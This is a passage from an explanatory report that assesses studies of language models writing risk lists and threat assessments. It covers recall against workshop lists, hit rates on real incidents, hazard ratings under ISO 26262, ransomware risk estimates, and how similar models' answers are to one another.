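Zhou and colleagues studied more than security risks. Their reference list came from eight workshops in which 45 AI practitioners brainstormed the risks of companion chatbots, which all of them used themselves. Each workshop had four to seven participants, lasted an hour and 45 minutes, and started without a list of risks. Together the participants named 244 distinct risks.

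The researchers compared the practitioners' 244 risks with the output of all the systems in their study, from a single prompt to the networks of simulated stakeholders described earlier. For each risk, software picked out the five system-written risks closest in meaning, and the researchers then checked the pairs by hand. They found at least one match for 108 of the practitioners' risks, or 44%.

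This figure pools several systems, and a risk counted as matched if any system's output matched it. Zhou and colleagues report scores for 30 variants, many of which differ only in how they rank the risks. Pooling can raise recall considerably. For example, if two lists each cover 30% of a reference list and share half of their matches, together they cover 45% of it. Someone who asks a chatbot once gets a single list, which would probably have matched fewer than 108 of the practitioners' risks.

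The figure might also be too low, because the researchers checked only the five closest candidates for each risk. If several systems produced nearly the same item, all five could have been versions of one wrong match, and a correct match ranked lower could have gone unchecked.

The reference list took 45 people an hour and 45 minutes each to produce, or almost 79 hours of human time. A single workshop would have had to name 107 different risks in 105 minutes to cover 44% of the 244 risks, and probably none did. The comparison shows that the systems together missed more than half of the risks that eight groups together thought of, but it doesn't show that a model's list would be less complete than one from a single ordinary risk workshop.

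The 44% also excludes risks that only the systems named, so it doesn't show whether they added many good risks or none. For example, one system wrote that staff may fear losing their jobs if emotional support becomes automated. If none of the 45 practitioners mentioned this risk, it would have had no effect on recall, however serious it was.

### Why the figures differ so much

The gap between 92% on VulnBank and 44% on companion chatbots comes partly from differences between the reference lists. Security flaws have standard names, which both the tool and the scorer use. Risks from a workshop are much less uniform. One of the practitioners' risks was that users may feel harmed if the chatbot changes. If a system had written that an update could damage users' trust, a scorer might have to decide whether that was the same risk. Another of the practitioners' risks was the possibility of scams,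 which almost any item about fraud would match.

The two tasks also differ in scope. VulnBank is one application with a fixed set of functions, while the practitioners discussed companion chatbots in general, and the risks they raised included the difficulty of passing good laws and the obstacles facing new companies. Such a list is open-ended, so a model can write many sensible items and still miss a large share of the risks the practitioners raised.

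Scope can't explain the difference in scores between VulnBank and the biometric applications in the benchmark, since both studies covered security threats to particular systems. The matching method may explain some of it. Adamov and colleagues relied on an expert's judgement, while Mollaeefar and colleagues used sentence transformers, which can miss matches that a person would accept or accept matches that a person would reject. The difference is also consistent with the reference lists, because VulnBank's list consists of common flaws by design, while the benchmark was partly meant to include threats that experts find and novices don't.

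The models differed as well. Mollaeefar and colleagues attribute the differences between their tools about equally to the prompting and to the underlying models' reasoning ability. This suggests that newer models should do better on the same test, and OpenAI now describes even GPT-5 as a previous model. It also suggests that a strong model with a poor prompt could do worse than a weaker model with a good one. Zhou and colleagues don't name the model behind their systems, so we can't tell how much a newer one would have improved on 44%.

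No study has varied the matching rule, the documentation and the model one at a time against the same reference list, so the size of each effect is mostly unknown. The partial exception is documentation, which raised recall on VulnBank by 13 percentage points when some was added with the same model and reference list. The hypothetical stricter judge in the VulnBank example would lower recall by 11 points. With differences this large, an owner can learn very little from a recall figure without knowing the matching rule and what the model received.

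A recent model will probably list most of the standard flaws in an ordinary web application with decent documentation. The evidence supports less confidence about threats that take an expert to spot, or about a product's wider effects on its users. For those risks, it is safer to assume that a single list from a model leaves out a good deal, possibly more than half of what a large and varied group of people would name.

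### Lists written by people also have gaps

These studies mostly treat the human list as the standard, but human lists are incomplete too. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that people write down with the harms that later make the news. They used three sources:

- **Developers' risks** came from model cards, the pages on which developers document the models they share on the platform Hugging Face.
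- **Researchers' risks** came from the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks.
- **Recorded harms** came from the AI Incident Database, which had 869 incidents, based on news reports, in January 2025.

Only 9,668 of 461,181 model cards (2%) named any risks. Although 64,116 cards had a section related to risks, about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left in the template's default text. For many systems, then, the realistic alternative to a model-written list is no list, rather than one produced by practitioners in eight workshops.

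Rao and colleagues sorted the risks and incidents into seven categories, mostly with the language model GPT-4o. On a sample of 50 developers' risks, its choices agreed with those of human annotators 84% of the time. These are the shares for five of the categories:

| Category | Recorded incidents | Researchers' risks | Developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
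| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | under 1% |

The largest gap for developers is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. In one of them, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Developers wrote far more about bias and toxic content (44% of their risks) and about technical failures and limitations (37%). Those two categories together account for about half of the recorded incidents. Developers can observe such problems while building and testing a model, but they are less likely to see what criminals do with it later.

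These percentages measure how much of each source is about a given category, not recall. A list can name every important kind of fraud even if only 4% of its entries are about fraud. The incident database also records each new scam separately, whereas a good list needs to mention that type of scam only once. Rao and colleagues did not check, for each incident, whether anyone had listed the risk beforehand.

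News reports also record harm unevenly. They cover deepfake scams, which have a victim and a date, but miss gradual declines in the quality of people's jobs, even if those do more damage. Rao and colleagues therefore regard the researchers' attention to socioeconomic harm as foresight rather than a mistake. The low share for malicious use is harder to defend this way, because those incidents have already happened.

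The wording of the lists is further evidence of a gap. One developer's entry for a text-to-video model said only that it "outputs realistic faces". A lenient scorer could count this as covering the deepfake scam, although the entry doesn't mention fraud.

When researchers score a model against a list of risks that people wrote, any risk missing from that list has no effect on the score. If the list omits fraud, for example, a model gets the same recall whether or not it lists fraud. Recall therefore measures how much of the human list the model reproduces, which is only a rough guide to how many of the real risks it has found.

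The practitioners in the study by Zhou and colleagues included fraud among their risks. For a later experiment with teams of chatbot users, the researchers printed one sheet of 20 risks written by the practitioners and another of 20 written by the systems. The practitioners' sheet includes hacking and scams, while the systems' sheet has nothing about deliberate misuse of the chatbot. Both sheets are random samples from the highest-ranked risks, so the systems may have listed misuse elsewhere. But a reader who saw only the systems' sheet would have had no warning about the category with more than a fifth of the recorded incidents.

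## Are the listed risks real, specific and correctly ranked?

A list can have high recall and still be a poor guide, because bad items don't lower recall. Some items don't apply to the system. Others apply but are too vague to act on. An item can also be real and specific but carry the wrong likelihood or severity, so that the owner deals with it too late or spends too much on it. A model that rarely makes one of these errors may often make another. In published tests, most of the items that a good model writes do apply to the system, but models are much less reliable at rating how serious a risk is.

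### Scenarios checked against real incidents

Morozumi and Hayashi (2025), in *From Output to Process*, tested 23 models on CrossConnect, a system whose problems were already documented. It paired 28 people for a Japanese television broadcaster so that people from cities and from the regions could exchange ideas. A single developer, working from home, received the participants' profiles from the broadcaster. Software produced 70 pairings over five rounds, a language model wrote a reason for each pairing, and the developer sent the results back as an Excel file.

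All 23 models got the same prompt. It described the system in detail, down to the developer's home office and the broadcaster's basic Excel skills. Its instructions were to write 25 concrete incident scenarios, avoid generic risks and not focus too much on security. Each model ran three times, which gave 1,725 scenarios in total.

One expert then judged every scenario. A scenario counted as a hit if it described an incident that appeared in the project's internal reports or emails. It counted as unusable if it contradicted the system description, was too abstract for anyone to plan a fix, or described a general IT risk with no direct link to the AI system. Other scenarios were plausible, but the project had no record of them happening. These are the results for six of the models:

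| Model | Hits | Plausible, no recorded incident | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick Turbo | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 64% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 51% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 9% | 40% | 51% |

The best hit rate was 58.2%, so 14 or 15 of the 25 scenarios in a typical list matched something that had really gone wrong. The worst was 9.3%, or about two scenarios. Across all 23 models, the average was 36% hits and 16% unusable scenarios. Some models also varied a lot between runs; for example, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's hit rate was half its average.

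This is good evidence that a model can identify risks specific to one system. It is also a reason not to assume that every well-known model can do this. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and one was GPT-3.5, so their ranking is of little use for choosing a model now.

### What a hit rate measures

A hit rate is a share of the list, so it is closer to precision than to recall. Suppose a project had five recorded incidents and two models each wrote 25 scenarios. The first model writes 15 about one of the incidents and ten about things that never happened. The second writes one about each of the five incidents and 20 about things that never happened. The first model has a hit rate of 60% but has found only one incident, while the second has a hit rate of 20% and has found all five. Morozumi and Hayashi don't report how many different incidents CrossConnect had or how many each model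 found, so the models with the highest hit rates may not have produced the most complete lists.

The standard for a hit was also uneven. The documented bug left some participants with few or no matches. The paper credits Llama 4 Maverick Turbo with identifying this failure, but the model's scenario mentions only a bug in the algorithm and unexpected results, which would fit almost any software fault. It also credits Gemini 2.5 Flash for a scenario in which a bug pairs people with very different skills, which is a different problem from giving them few or no matches.

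An "unusable" scenario in this study is not necessarily a false one. The expert rejected one scenario as too abstract: the reasons for each match are so generic that participants don't find them convincing. This is arguably more specific than "the algorithm has a bug", because it names the faulty output, the people who see it and the effect on them. The expert also rejected, as a general IT risk, a scenario in which someone breaks into the developer's home Wi-Fi and steals participants' data. Yet the paper praises Llama 4 Maverick Turbo for mentioning malware on the developer's home PC. Either could expose the same data, and the system's owner would probably want to know about both.

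To check the scoring, the same expert judged 173 of the scenarios again three months later and gave nearly identical answers. This shows that the expert was consistent, but a consistent expert can still be too lenient. A second expert might have raised or lowered all the hit rates, or changed the models' ranking.

### Can a reader recognise a good list?

Polished writing does not indicate accurate content. Morozumi and Hayashi measured how varied each model's vocabulary was, how complex its sentences were, and how often it used any of 45 technical terms relevant to the system, and they report that none of these had a meaningful correlation with the hit rate. Their figures for the 23 models give a correlation of about zero for vocabulary and a weak correlation of 0.26 for sentence complexity, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

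For technical terms, however, the same figures give a correlation of 0.58. A list that keeps using the system's own terms is probably about that system rather than IT in general, so it has more chances to score a hit. The correlation therefore isn't really evidence that fluency matters. A reader can quickly check whether a list uses the system's terms, although a model can also use the right terms in an empty sentence.

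The paper's explanation is that models reason in different ways. "Top-down" models, which start by breaking the system into people, data flows and technologies, had an average hit rate of about 47%. "Framework-first" models, which start from general categories of risk and fill them in, averaged about 38%. "Bottom-up" models, which brainstorm abstract risks and then fit them to the system, averaged about 22%.

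The pattern suggests that top-down reasoning helps, but the evidence that it does is thin. Reasoning logs were available for only eight models, so the expert classified the other 15 from their scenarios. The expert treated identifying the algorithm bug as one sign of top-down reasoning, but identifying it also counted as a hit, so the classification partly depended on the result it was supposed to explain. All three top-down models with logs were Google's Gemini models, so it is hard to separate the effect of their reasoning from that of everything else they share. Llama 4 Maverick, which the expert also classified as top-down, had a lower hit rate than nine framework-first models. Morozumi and Hayashi acknowledge the risk of circular reasoning and suggest testing whether prompting a model to break the system into its parts first improves its list. That would be a much better test, and a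 system's owner could easily run it.

### From a category to something a tester can try

The CrossConnect study doesn't show how many scenarios were vague, because its unusable scenarios also include false and out-of-scope ones. Verreydt and colleagues address vagueness more directly with the face-recognition login mentioned earlier. A traditional STRIDE tool produces the threat "User can be spoofed". A language-model tool can instead describe an attacker getting into the user's device by showing the camera a high-quality photograph or video of the user, which is specific enough for a tester to try right away.

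But an item can be specific and still not describe a threat. One tool in Verreydt and colleagues' examples, STRIDE GPT, listed as a threat that the system should log all successful and failed login attempts. This is a safeguard, and the reader has to work out which threat it addresses. Verreydt and colleagues also want a description to argue why the threat matters, including its likelihood and impact. This is sensible because an engineer with 30 specific threats still has to choose where to start. But the description is then only as good as the model's judgement of both.

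### Rating hazards in cars

The car industry offers an unusually clear test of that judgement, because a safety standard, ISO 26262, sets out how engineers should rate hazards. For each dangerous situation a malfunction could cause, they rate exposure (how often cars are in that situation), severity (how badly people could be hurt) and controllability (how well the driver or others could avoid the harm). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, while levels A to D require increasingly strict safety measures.

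For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 of these cases from industrial projects and used 1,000 of them to test nine models, including GPT-5.5. Every case involved the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and other traffic varied. Certified engineers had rated the cases in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the disagreements.

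The models wrote plausible descriptions of the hazards. They almost always identified the people at risk correctly, mostly scoring above 0.9 out of 1. But even the best model scored only 0.2 for how well its account of events fitted the specific situation. In one example, the model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle ahead. The engineers had written that the road runs downhill and the other vehicle is 33 metres away, and both facts affect whether the driver can stop in time. The scenario printed in the paper gives the distance but doesn't mention a slope, so some of the low scores may reflect details the models never received.

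The models did poorly on the safety levels. Wu and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, which starts with a separate score for each level:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall mean the same as they do for a list of risks, but here they are calculated separately for each safety level. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the levels' F1 scores, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Suppose 60 of 100 cases are QM and the rest are spread over levels A, B and C. A model that always answers "QM" is right 60% of the time. Its precision for QM is 60% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Its F1 is zero for the other three levels, so its macro-F1 is only 0.19.

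GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1, 0.261, and assigned the right severity level to 41.5% of the cases. For comparison, the researchers wrote a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity to any case with a pedestrian or cyclist. These rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Each model saw three solved cases before it answered. In half of the tests, the prompt also told it to write out its reasoning step by step. This instruction is commonly used to improve a model's answers, but here it made the models underrate many more hazards. Of the cases that the engineers had placed at levels A to C, the models rated 14.9% as QM without the instruction and 41.0% with it. For level C, the highest in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A carmaker that used these ratings to decide which hazards needed safety measures would have dropped the cases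 rated QM.

Accuracy alone would not have shown this problem. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose for most of the models, including from 24% to 53% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. QM was a common correct answer, so a model could gain accuracy just by choosing it more often.

The model also rated some risks too high. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is slowing from 40 km/h. The model gave the same exposure and severity ratings as the engineers but rated the situation as very hard to control, while the engineers thought the driver had room to react. This difference raised the safety level from B to D.

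The reference here is engineers' judgement rather than accident statistics. Hazards from other malfunctions might be easier or harder to rate. The result also applies only loosely to chatbots, which have no equivalent of the ISO table. But a model that has trouble applying a written standard after seeing three solved cases is unlikely to rate risks more reliably where no standard exists.

### Estimating the risk of cyberattacks

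A study of cybercrime seems to suggest the opposite. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) compared nine cybersecurity experts' estimates of how much AI would help criminals use ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses with estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented experts with different backgrounds. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

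The researchers split the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. For each part, the experts and the model had a baseline value for attackers without AI. They estimated the new value if attackers had an AI that could solve a given cybersecurity test task, and repeated this for harder and easier tasks. The human experts also discussed their first estimates and revised them.

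The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. These gaps compound because total risk is calculated by multiplying the estimates together. If a model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of the experts', its total is an eighth of theirs. In the study, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

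The model was also less consistent. It sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help criminals less than one that could solve only easier tasks, even though the prompt stated that the first AI could solve the easier ones too. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave identical answers for every level of difficulty. But on average the experts were better at giving wide ranges when their estimates were far from the group's and narrow ones when they were close.

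### Why a model can be close and still rank badly

The results from cars and cybercrime are compatible, partly because a probability leaves little room for large errors. If a step succeeds 60% of the time without AI, and AI can only help, every sensible answer lies between 60% and 100%. Someone who always answers 80% will never be more than 20 percentage points away. This baseline therefore accounts for much of the agreement between the model and the experts. The car models had solved examples to learn from, but no such baseline for each new case. The model and the experts disagreed much more on the cybercrime estimates that had no upper limit.

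A small average error also doesn't ensure the right order. If experts put the likelihood of three risks at 50%, 52% and 54%, and a model puts them at 54%, 52% and 50%, the model is less than three points off on average but reverses the order. The scoring for cars was stricter about near misses, giving a model that chose level B for a level C hazard no more credit than one that chose QM.

Neither study compared the ratings with what later happened. Murray and colleagues say that all their experts might be far from the true values, so agreement with the experts shows only that the model gives roughly the answers they would. This could still save a lot of time for an organisation that would otherwise have asked experts. A model's estimate is most useful where the organisation can give it a real baseline, such as the number of fraudulent refill requests the pharmacy received last year. A model's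 "high" or "low" rating made without such a figure deserves much less trust.

### Do people notice the wrong items?

A wrong item does less damage if the person reviewing the list catches it. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) plans an experiment on this. It is a registered report, which sets out the method before the main data collection. In a pilot, 41 master's students each read about two scenarios, updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes. For each scenario, they had to pick out the realistic threats from a list of five real and five bogus ones.

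Some students could ask GPT-3.5 for advice, some had a data flow diagram, some had both and some had neither. These are the average results over both tasks, with the number of correct answers worked out from the other two columns:

| Help available | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct answers, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
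| GPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5 and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with GPT-3.5 accepted more real threats but also more bogus ones. Those who had only GPT-3.5 did barely better overall than those with no help, so the advice seems mostly to have made them accept threats more often. Students who had both GPT-3.5 and a diagram did little better than the ten correct answers expected from guessing. Each group had only about ten students, so this low score may be partly luck.

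All 21 students who consulted GPT-3.5 took the first advice it gave, and only two of them had any hands-on security experience. The advice was also poor. A poster about a pilot study, *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (2024), reports that ChatGPT labelled bogus threats as realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a student who takes the first answer would still accept those that remained.

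The "bogus" label is also debatable in places. One threat labeled bogus was that an attacker without an account could submit code to the GitHub repository. The reason given was that GitHub lets owners set rules that protect parts of a repository, but a reviewer might reasonably ask whether this owner had set them.

*Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a slide presentation by Mbaka (2025), reports that the later experiment found no benefit from the extra help. Participants given a diagram, model advice or both did no better than those given neither. Having both was no better than having one, and the diagram and the advice were equivalent. The slides give no figures, so the advice may have had no effect, or it may again have led people to accept more threats of both kinds, with the gains and losses cancelling out. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security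 threats*, by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, supports the finding about diagrams. According to Mbaka, the 98 participants in that experiment judged threats equally well with and without a diagram.

People who know a system well may do better. The bank experts who reviewed Auspex's output rejected about a third of its threats, but nobody knows how many wrong ones they let through. To find out, a researcher would have to plant errors in that output and count how many the reviewers catch.

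*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper to the cybercrime study, describes one test in which a cybersecurity expert was given some deliberately falsified estimates to review. The expert argued that three of them were wrong. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and specialists can probably spot a wrong number in their own field more easily than an incorrect description of a safeguard in a fluent paragraph. An organisation could run the same check with little effort by adding a few false risks to a model's list before its own staff review it, and removing them afterwards.

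### The costs of false, vague and misranked items

The time it takes to rule out a false item varies a great deal. Mbaka and Tuma point out that a security specialist can quickly judge a familiar threat, such as SQL injection on a public web page. For a threat specific to one kind of system, the specialist may have to go back to the diagrams, the requirements and catalogues of known attacks. False items that seem tailored to the system therefore often take the longest to rule out. If 14 of the 40 items on the pharmacy's list were false and each took 20 minutes to rule out, the pharmacy would lose nearly five hours. That is a small loss if the other 26 are useful, but the loss grows if someone accepts a false item and engineers build a safeguard against a problem that doesn't exist.

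Vague items waste less time at first, but they are harder to remove. An item such as "Refills could be misused" may stay on the pharmacy's list for years and give the impression that someone has dealt with the subject. Morozumi and Hayashi warn that generic scenarios can create a false sense of security in this way.

Rating a real risk too low can do more harm than listing a false one. A reviewer can reject a false item, but a risk rated too low may drop off the list, and then nobody will see it to correct the rating. Owners should therefore accept a fair number of false items in exchange for fewer wrongly dismissed risks, and be especially suspicious of a prompt that makes the list conveniently short.

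A reviewer who doesn't have time to read everything can check a random sample of the items the model rated as low. If one in five of a large number of low-rated items is actually serious, a sample of ten has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one serious item. Finding one would be reason enough to read the rest.

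## Why do the lists miss some kinds of risk?

A model can leave out a risk for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different fix. Few people may have written about the risk. The model may be able to recognise the risk but keep giving more typical answers, however often someone runs the prompt. The description of the system may leave out the fact that gives rise to the risk. Or the model may weigh harms differently from the people who would suffer them. There is some evidence for all four, but most of it comes from tasks that only resemble writing a risk list.

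### Risks that few people have written about

Language models learn from text, and people have written far more about biased hiring software than about what happens when two companies' AI agents negotiate with each other. A model's list of risks will probably have the same imbalance. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an imbalance can arise, although the tool it describes relies on web searches rather than on a model's memory.

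The tool checks each of the 24 subcategories of risk in the MIT Risk Repository. For example, with an in-car voice assistant, it forms the claim that unfair discrimination is a risk, splits this into narrower claims about parts of the system, and searches Google for evidence on each. It keeps the risk on its list if the evidence supports more than half of the narrower claims. If a search finds nothing useful, the tool counts that narrower claim as unsupported, just as it would if the evidence contradicted it.

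The lists therefore tend to omit risks that little has been written about. When Tirupathi and colleagues ran the tool on 269 uses of language models, it more often rejected multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, even where they applied. Well-documented risks can also be listed on weak evidence. For a system that analyses data to run a vehicle fleet more efficiently, the tool put the probability of exposure to toxic content at 0.98. Its evidence, a passage saying that training data from public websites is likely to contain toxic text, is of almost no use to a fleet manager.

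The tool did well in tests that favoured documented risks. The researchers took 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and had a model rewrite each one as a neutral description of the system before anything had gone wrong. The tool accepted the risk behind the incident in 196 cases. But all of these risks had already led to reported incidents, and a web search might have found the reports.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered the same questions and accepted 199 of the 200 risks. It also accepted 32 of 120 inapplicable risks that ChatGPT had written as examples. When the researchers reworded the claims to state that the risk did *not* apply, that number rose to 55. Its near-perfect score therefore partly reflects a tendency to accept risks whether or not they apply. Even so, a model can probably identify many risks that it wouldn't have listed unprompted, which is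 a good reason to give it a checklist.

If a model had to give a source for each risk, its list would leave out the risks that nobody has documented, unless the model invented sources for them. When Tirupathi and colleagues checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B, only a third had the title of a real paper. They recommend treating a lack of evidence as a gap in what people know, not as a reason to rule out the risk.

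### Risks that are never the first answer

A lack of documentation can't explain every omission. In 2024, Allaham and Diakopoulos found that GPT-4 hardly mentioned some harms that newspapers covered regularly. They collected negative impacts of AI from articles by 266 news outlets in 30 countries. They then gave models 514 descriptions of technologies from these articles, asked for one negative impact each time, and compared the results with the impacts in the news. These are the shares for six of their ten categories:

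| Category | News articles | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42% | 27% | 25% | 42% |
| Privacy | 17% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Economic impacts | 10% | 25% | 33% | 14% |
| AI governance | 7% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| AI-generated content | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Autonomous system safety | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% |

AI governance problems, such as a lack of accountability for how companies build and test their systems, accounted for 37 of the 514 impacts from the news but only four of the impacts GPT-4 listed.

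Much of this is probably because the prompt asked for a single impact. Suppose job losses are the most typical concern about every technology and poor accountability is the fourth. A model that always gives the most typical answer will write about jobs 514 times and never about accountability, even if it could describe both in detail. If the prompt asked for 25 risks, accountability might well appear on every list. The gaps in a long list are therefore probably smaller than those in the table.

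The Mistral model in the last column had extra training on about 32,000 impacts from news articles, and it mentioned governance almost as often as the newspapers did. Its closer match was expected, because the researchers used the same source for comparison. The result still shows that a small model can cover categories that a much larger one rarely mentions.

These models are old, and the categories overlap. For example, deepfakes that defraud companies came under societal impacts, while voice-cloning scams came under AI-generated content. Some of the differences may therefore come from how the risks were sorted.

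Reading the items one at a time would not have revealed the gaps, since Allaham and Diakopoulos rated 99% of the impacts GPT-4 listed very plausible. The pharmacy could run a small version of their check by sorting its list into categories and looking for categories with few or no items.

### Why ten lists may add little to one

If a model tends to give typical answers, running it again will mostly produce more of them, and switching to another model may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models. Software scored how close pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the 25 models the paper covers in detail, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71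 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they score as fairly similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs with clearly different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Nobody collected human answers for comparison, and people may repeat each other a good deal too.

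Counting ideas is easier to interpret than scoring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. To summarise how varied the answers were, they calculated an effective number of ideas, where *p* is each idea's share of the total:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

The effective number is 3 when three ideas are equally common. If one idea has 80% of the total and the other two have 10% each, it is only 1.9, because the two rare ideas contribute so little. The time metaphors had an effective number of 6.2, but much of this variety came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics in the study, so a request for risks might produce more variety.

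Neither study looked specifically at risk lists, but it is easy to see why shared habits would matter there. Suppose that one list covers 40% of a system's risks on average. The benefit of further lists depends on whether they tend to miss the same risks:

| Chance that a risk appears on any one list | Covered by one list | By three lists | By ten lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for every risk | 40% | 78% | 99% |
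| 78% for half of the risks, 2% for the rest | 40% | 52% | 59% |
| 100% for some risks, 0% for the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the first row, all ten lists miss a given risk only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). In the second row, the later lists mostly repeat the familiar half, and about 82% of the unfamiliar half is still missing after ten lists (0.98¹⁰). An owner might mistake the agreement among these lists for a sign that they are complete.

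Repeated runs can't reveal this kind of gap by themselves. In the bug-finding study described earlier, the total from all ten runs leaves out any bug that all ten missed.

Models may give similar answers because of how they are trained. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites research that found a narrower range of concepts in models after alignment training, which steers them towards answers that people prefer. It also discusses training models on text written by other models. Over several generations, this can remove the rarest parts of what a model has learned, which could well include unusual risks. The evidence on alignment training is mixed, because other research found that models trained on people's preferences can do better than models without that training when judged on quality as well as variety.

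People who consult a model may also start to think alike. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a study in which different users had more similar ideas when they used a language model as a creative aid. If five pharmacists each ask a chatbot about risks before a workshop, they may arrive with similar lists. It seems better for them to write down their own ideas before they ask.

Changing the prompt probably helps more than repeating it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the variety of answers. They also point out that the rarer metaphors appeared even without a special prompt, so the models could already produce them. For its risk list, the pharmacy could vary the prompt by using a different checklist or simulated stakeholders. But the study measured variety, and a more varied list could contain more irrelevant risks.

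### Facts missing from the description

More variety won't supply a fact about the system that nobody wrote down. One of the risks that LITMUS wrongly rejected comes from Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying division because of inaccurate price predictions. The neutral description was of a model that forecasts house prices. The tool found research on highly accurate models of this kind, so it rejected the risk that the system might not be good enough.

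The lists miss some risks partly because researchers are more likely to publish a model that works. The prompt for rewriting the incidents also asked only for a description of the AI tasks, so the rewritten descriptions probably didn't mention that a company would buy homes based on the forecasts. Without that fact, it is hard to see how a modest pricing error could close a whole division.

Another example in the same prompt is a self-driving shuttle that collided with a delivery truck in Las Vegas on its first day of service. The neutral version describes the shuttle as travelling between its stops "with precision and reliability" and doesn't mention human drivers. Product descriptions often read like this because people write them to explain what a product is for. A model could still list collisions as a risk, but it would have to guess which situations the shuttle handles badly.

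Tirupathi and colleagues report that their tool finds less evidence when a description is terse, but they don't measure how many risks it misses as a result. The study by Adamov and colleagues gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In its practice bank, the GPT-5 tool missed about half as many flaws when it had some project documentation as when it had only the diagram, although chance may explain part of the difference.

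An owner can reduce this problem by having the model write questions about missing facts. False statements are harder to deal with because they don't prompt questions. If the pharmacy writes in its description that a pharmacist approves every refill, but the software approves some automatically at night, nothing in the description would lead the model to write a question about night-time refills.

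### Differences in judging harm

People and models may disagree about which harms belong on a list even when both have all the facts. The most direct evidence is still the AHA! experiment, in which crowd workers and GPT-3 emphasised different harms, but a result from one very old model is weak evidence about models in general.

The ECHO study might have provided newer evidence, but it pooled the students' answers with ChatGPT's. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *Echoes of AI Harms*, gave 251 students and ChatGPT short scenarios about biased systems for hiring and diagnosis, and asked them to choose up to two harms for each from a fixed list. In the hiring scenarios, each combination of stakeholder and bias received 14 to 19 answers, so ChatGPT's single vote could rarely have changed a result.

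The study shows how a procedure can hide a harm, whether people or models do the judging. Tantalaki and colleagues kept a harm in their main results if at least half of the annotators chose it, or if it was among the most popular when none reached half. In one set of answers, 80% of annotators chose damage to patients' health and 40% chose alienation, so only the first appeared. A second version of the results included alienation, after a statistical test showed that annotators had chosen it unusually often for that type of bias. The fixed list that students and models chose from also left out harms to society as a whole, such as environmental damage, because the researchers considered them too diffuse to trace to particular design decisions.

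People also disagree with each other, so a model has no single human judgement to match. When three experts checked a sample of LITMUS's output, any two of them agreed only 67% of the time on whether a piece of evidence was relevant to the risk. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements on each of a large set of model answers and found that models' ratings matched people's less well on answers people disagreed about. Those judgements were about the quality of ordinary answers, but if the same is true of judgements about how serious harms are, a model that shortens a list to the "most important" items will be least reliable on risks that matter greatly to some people and little to others.

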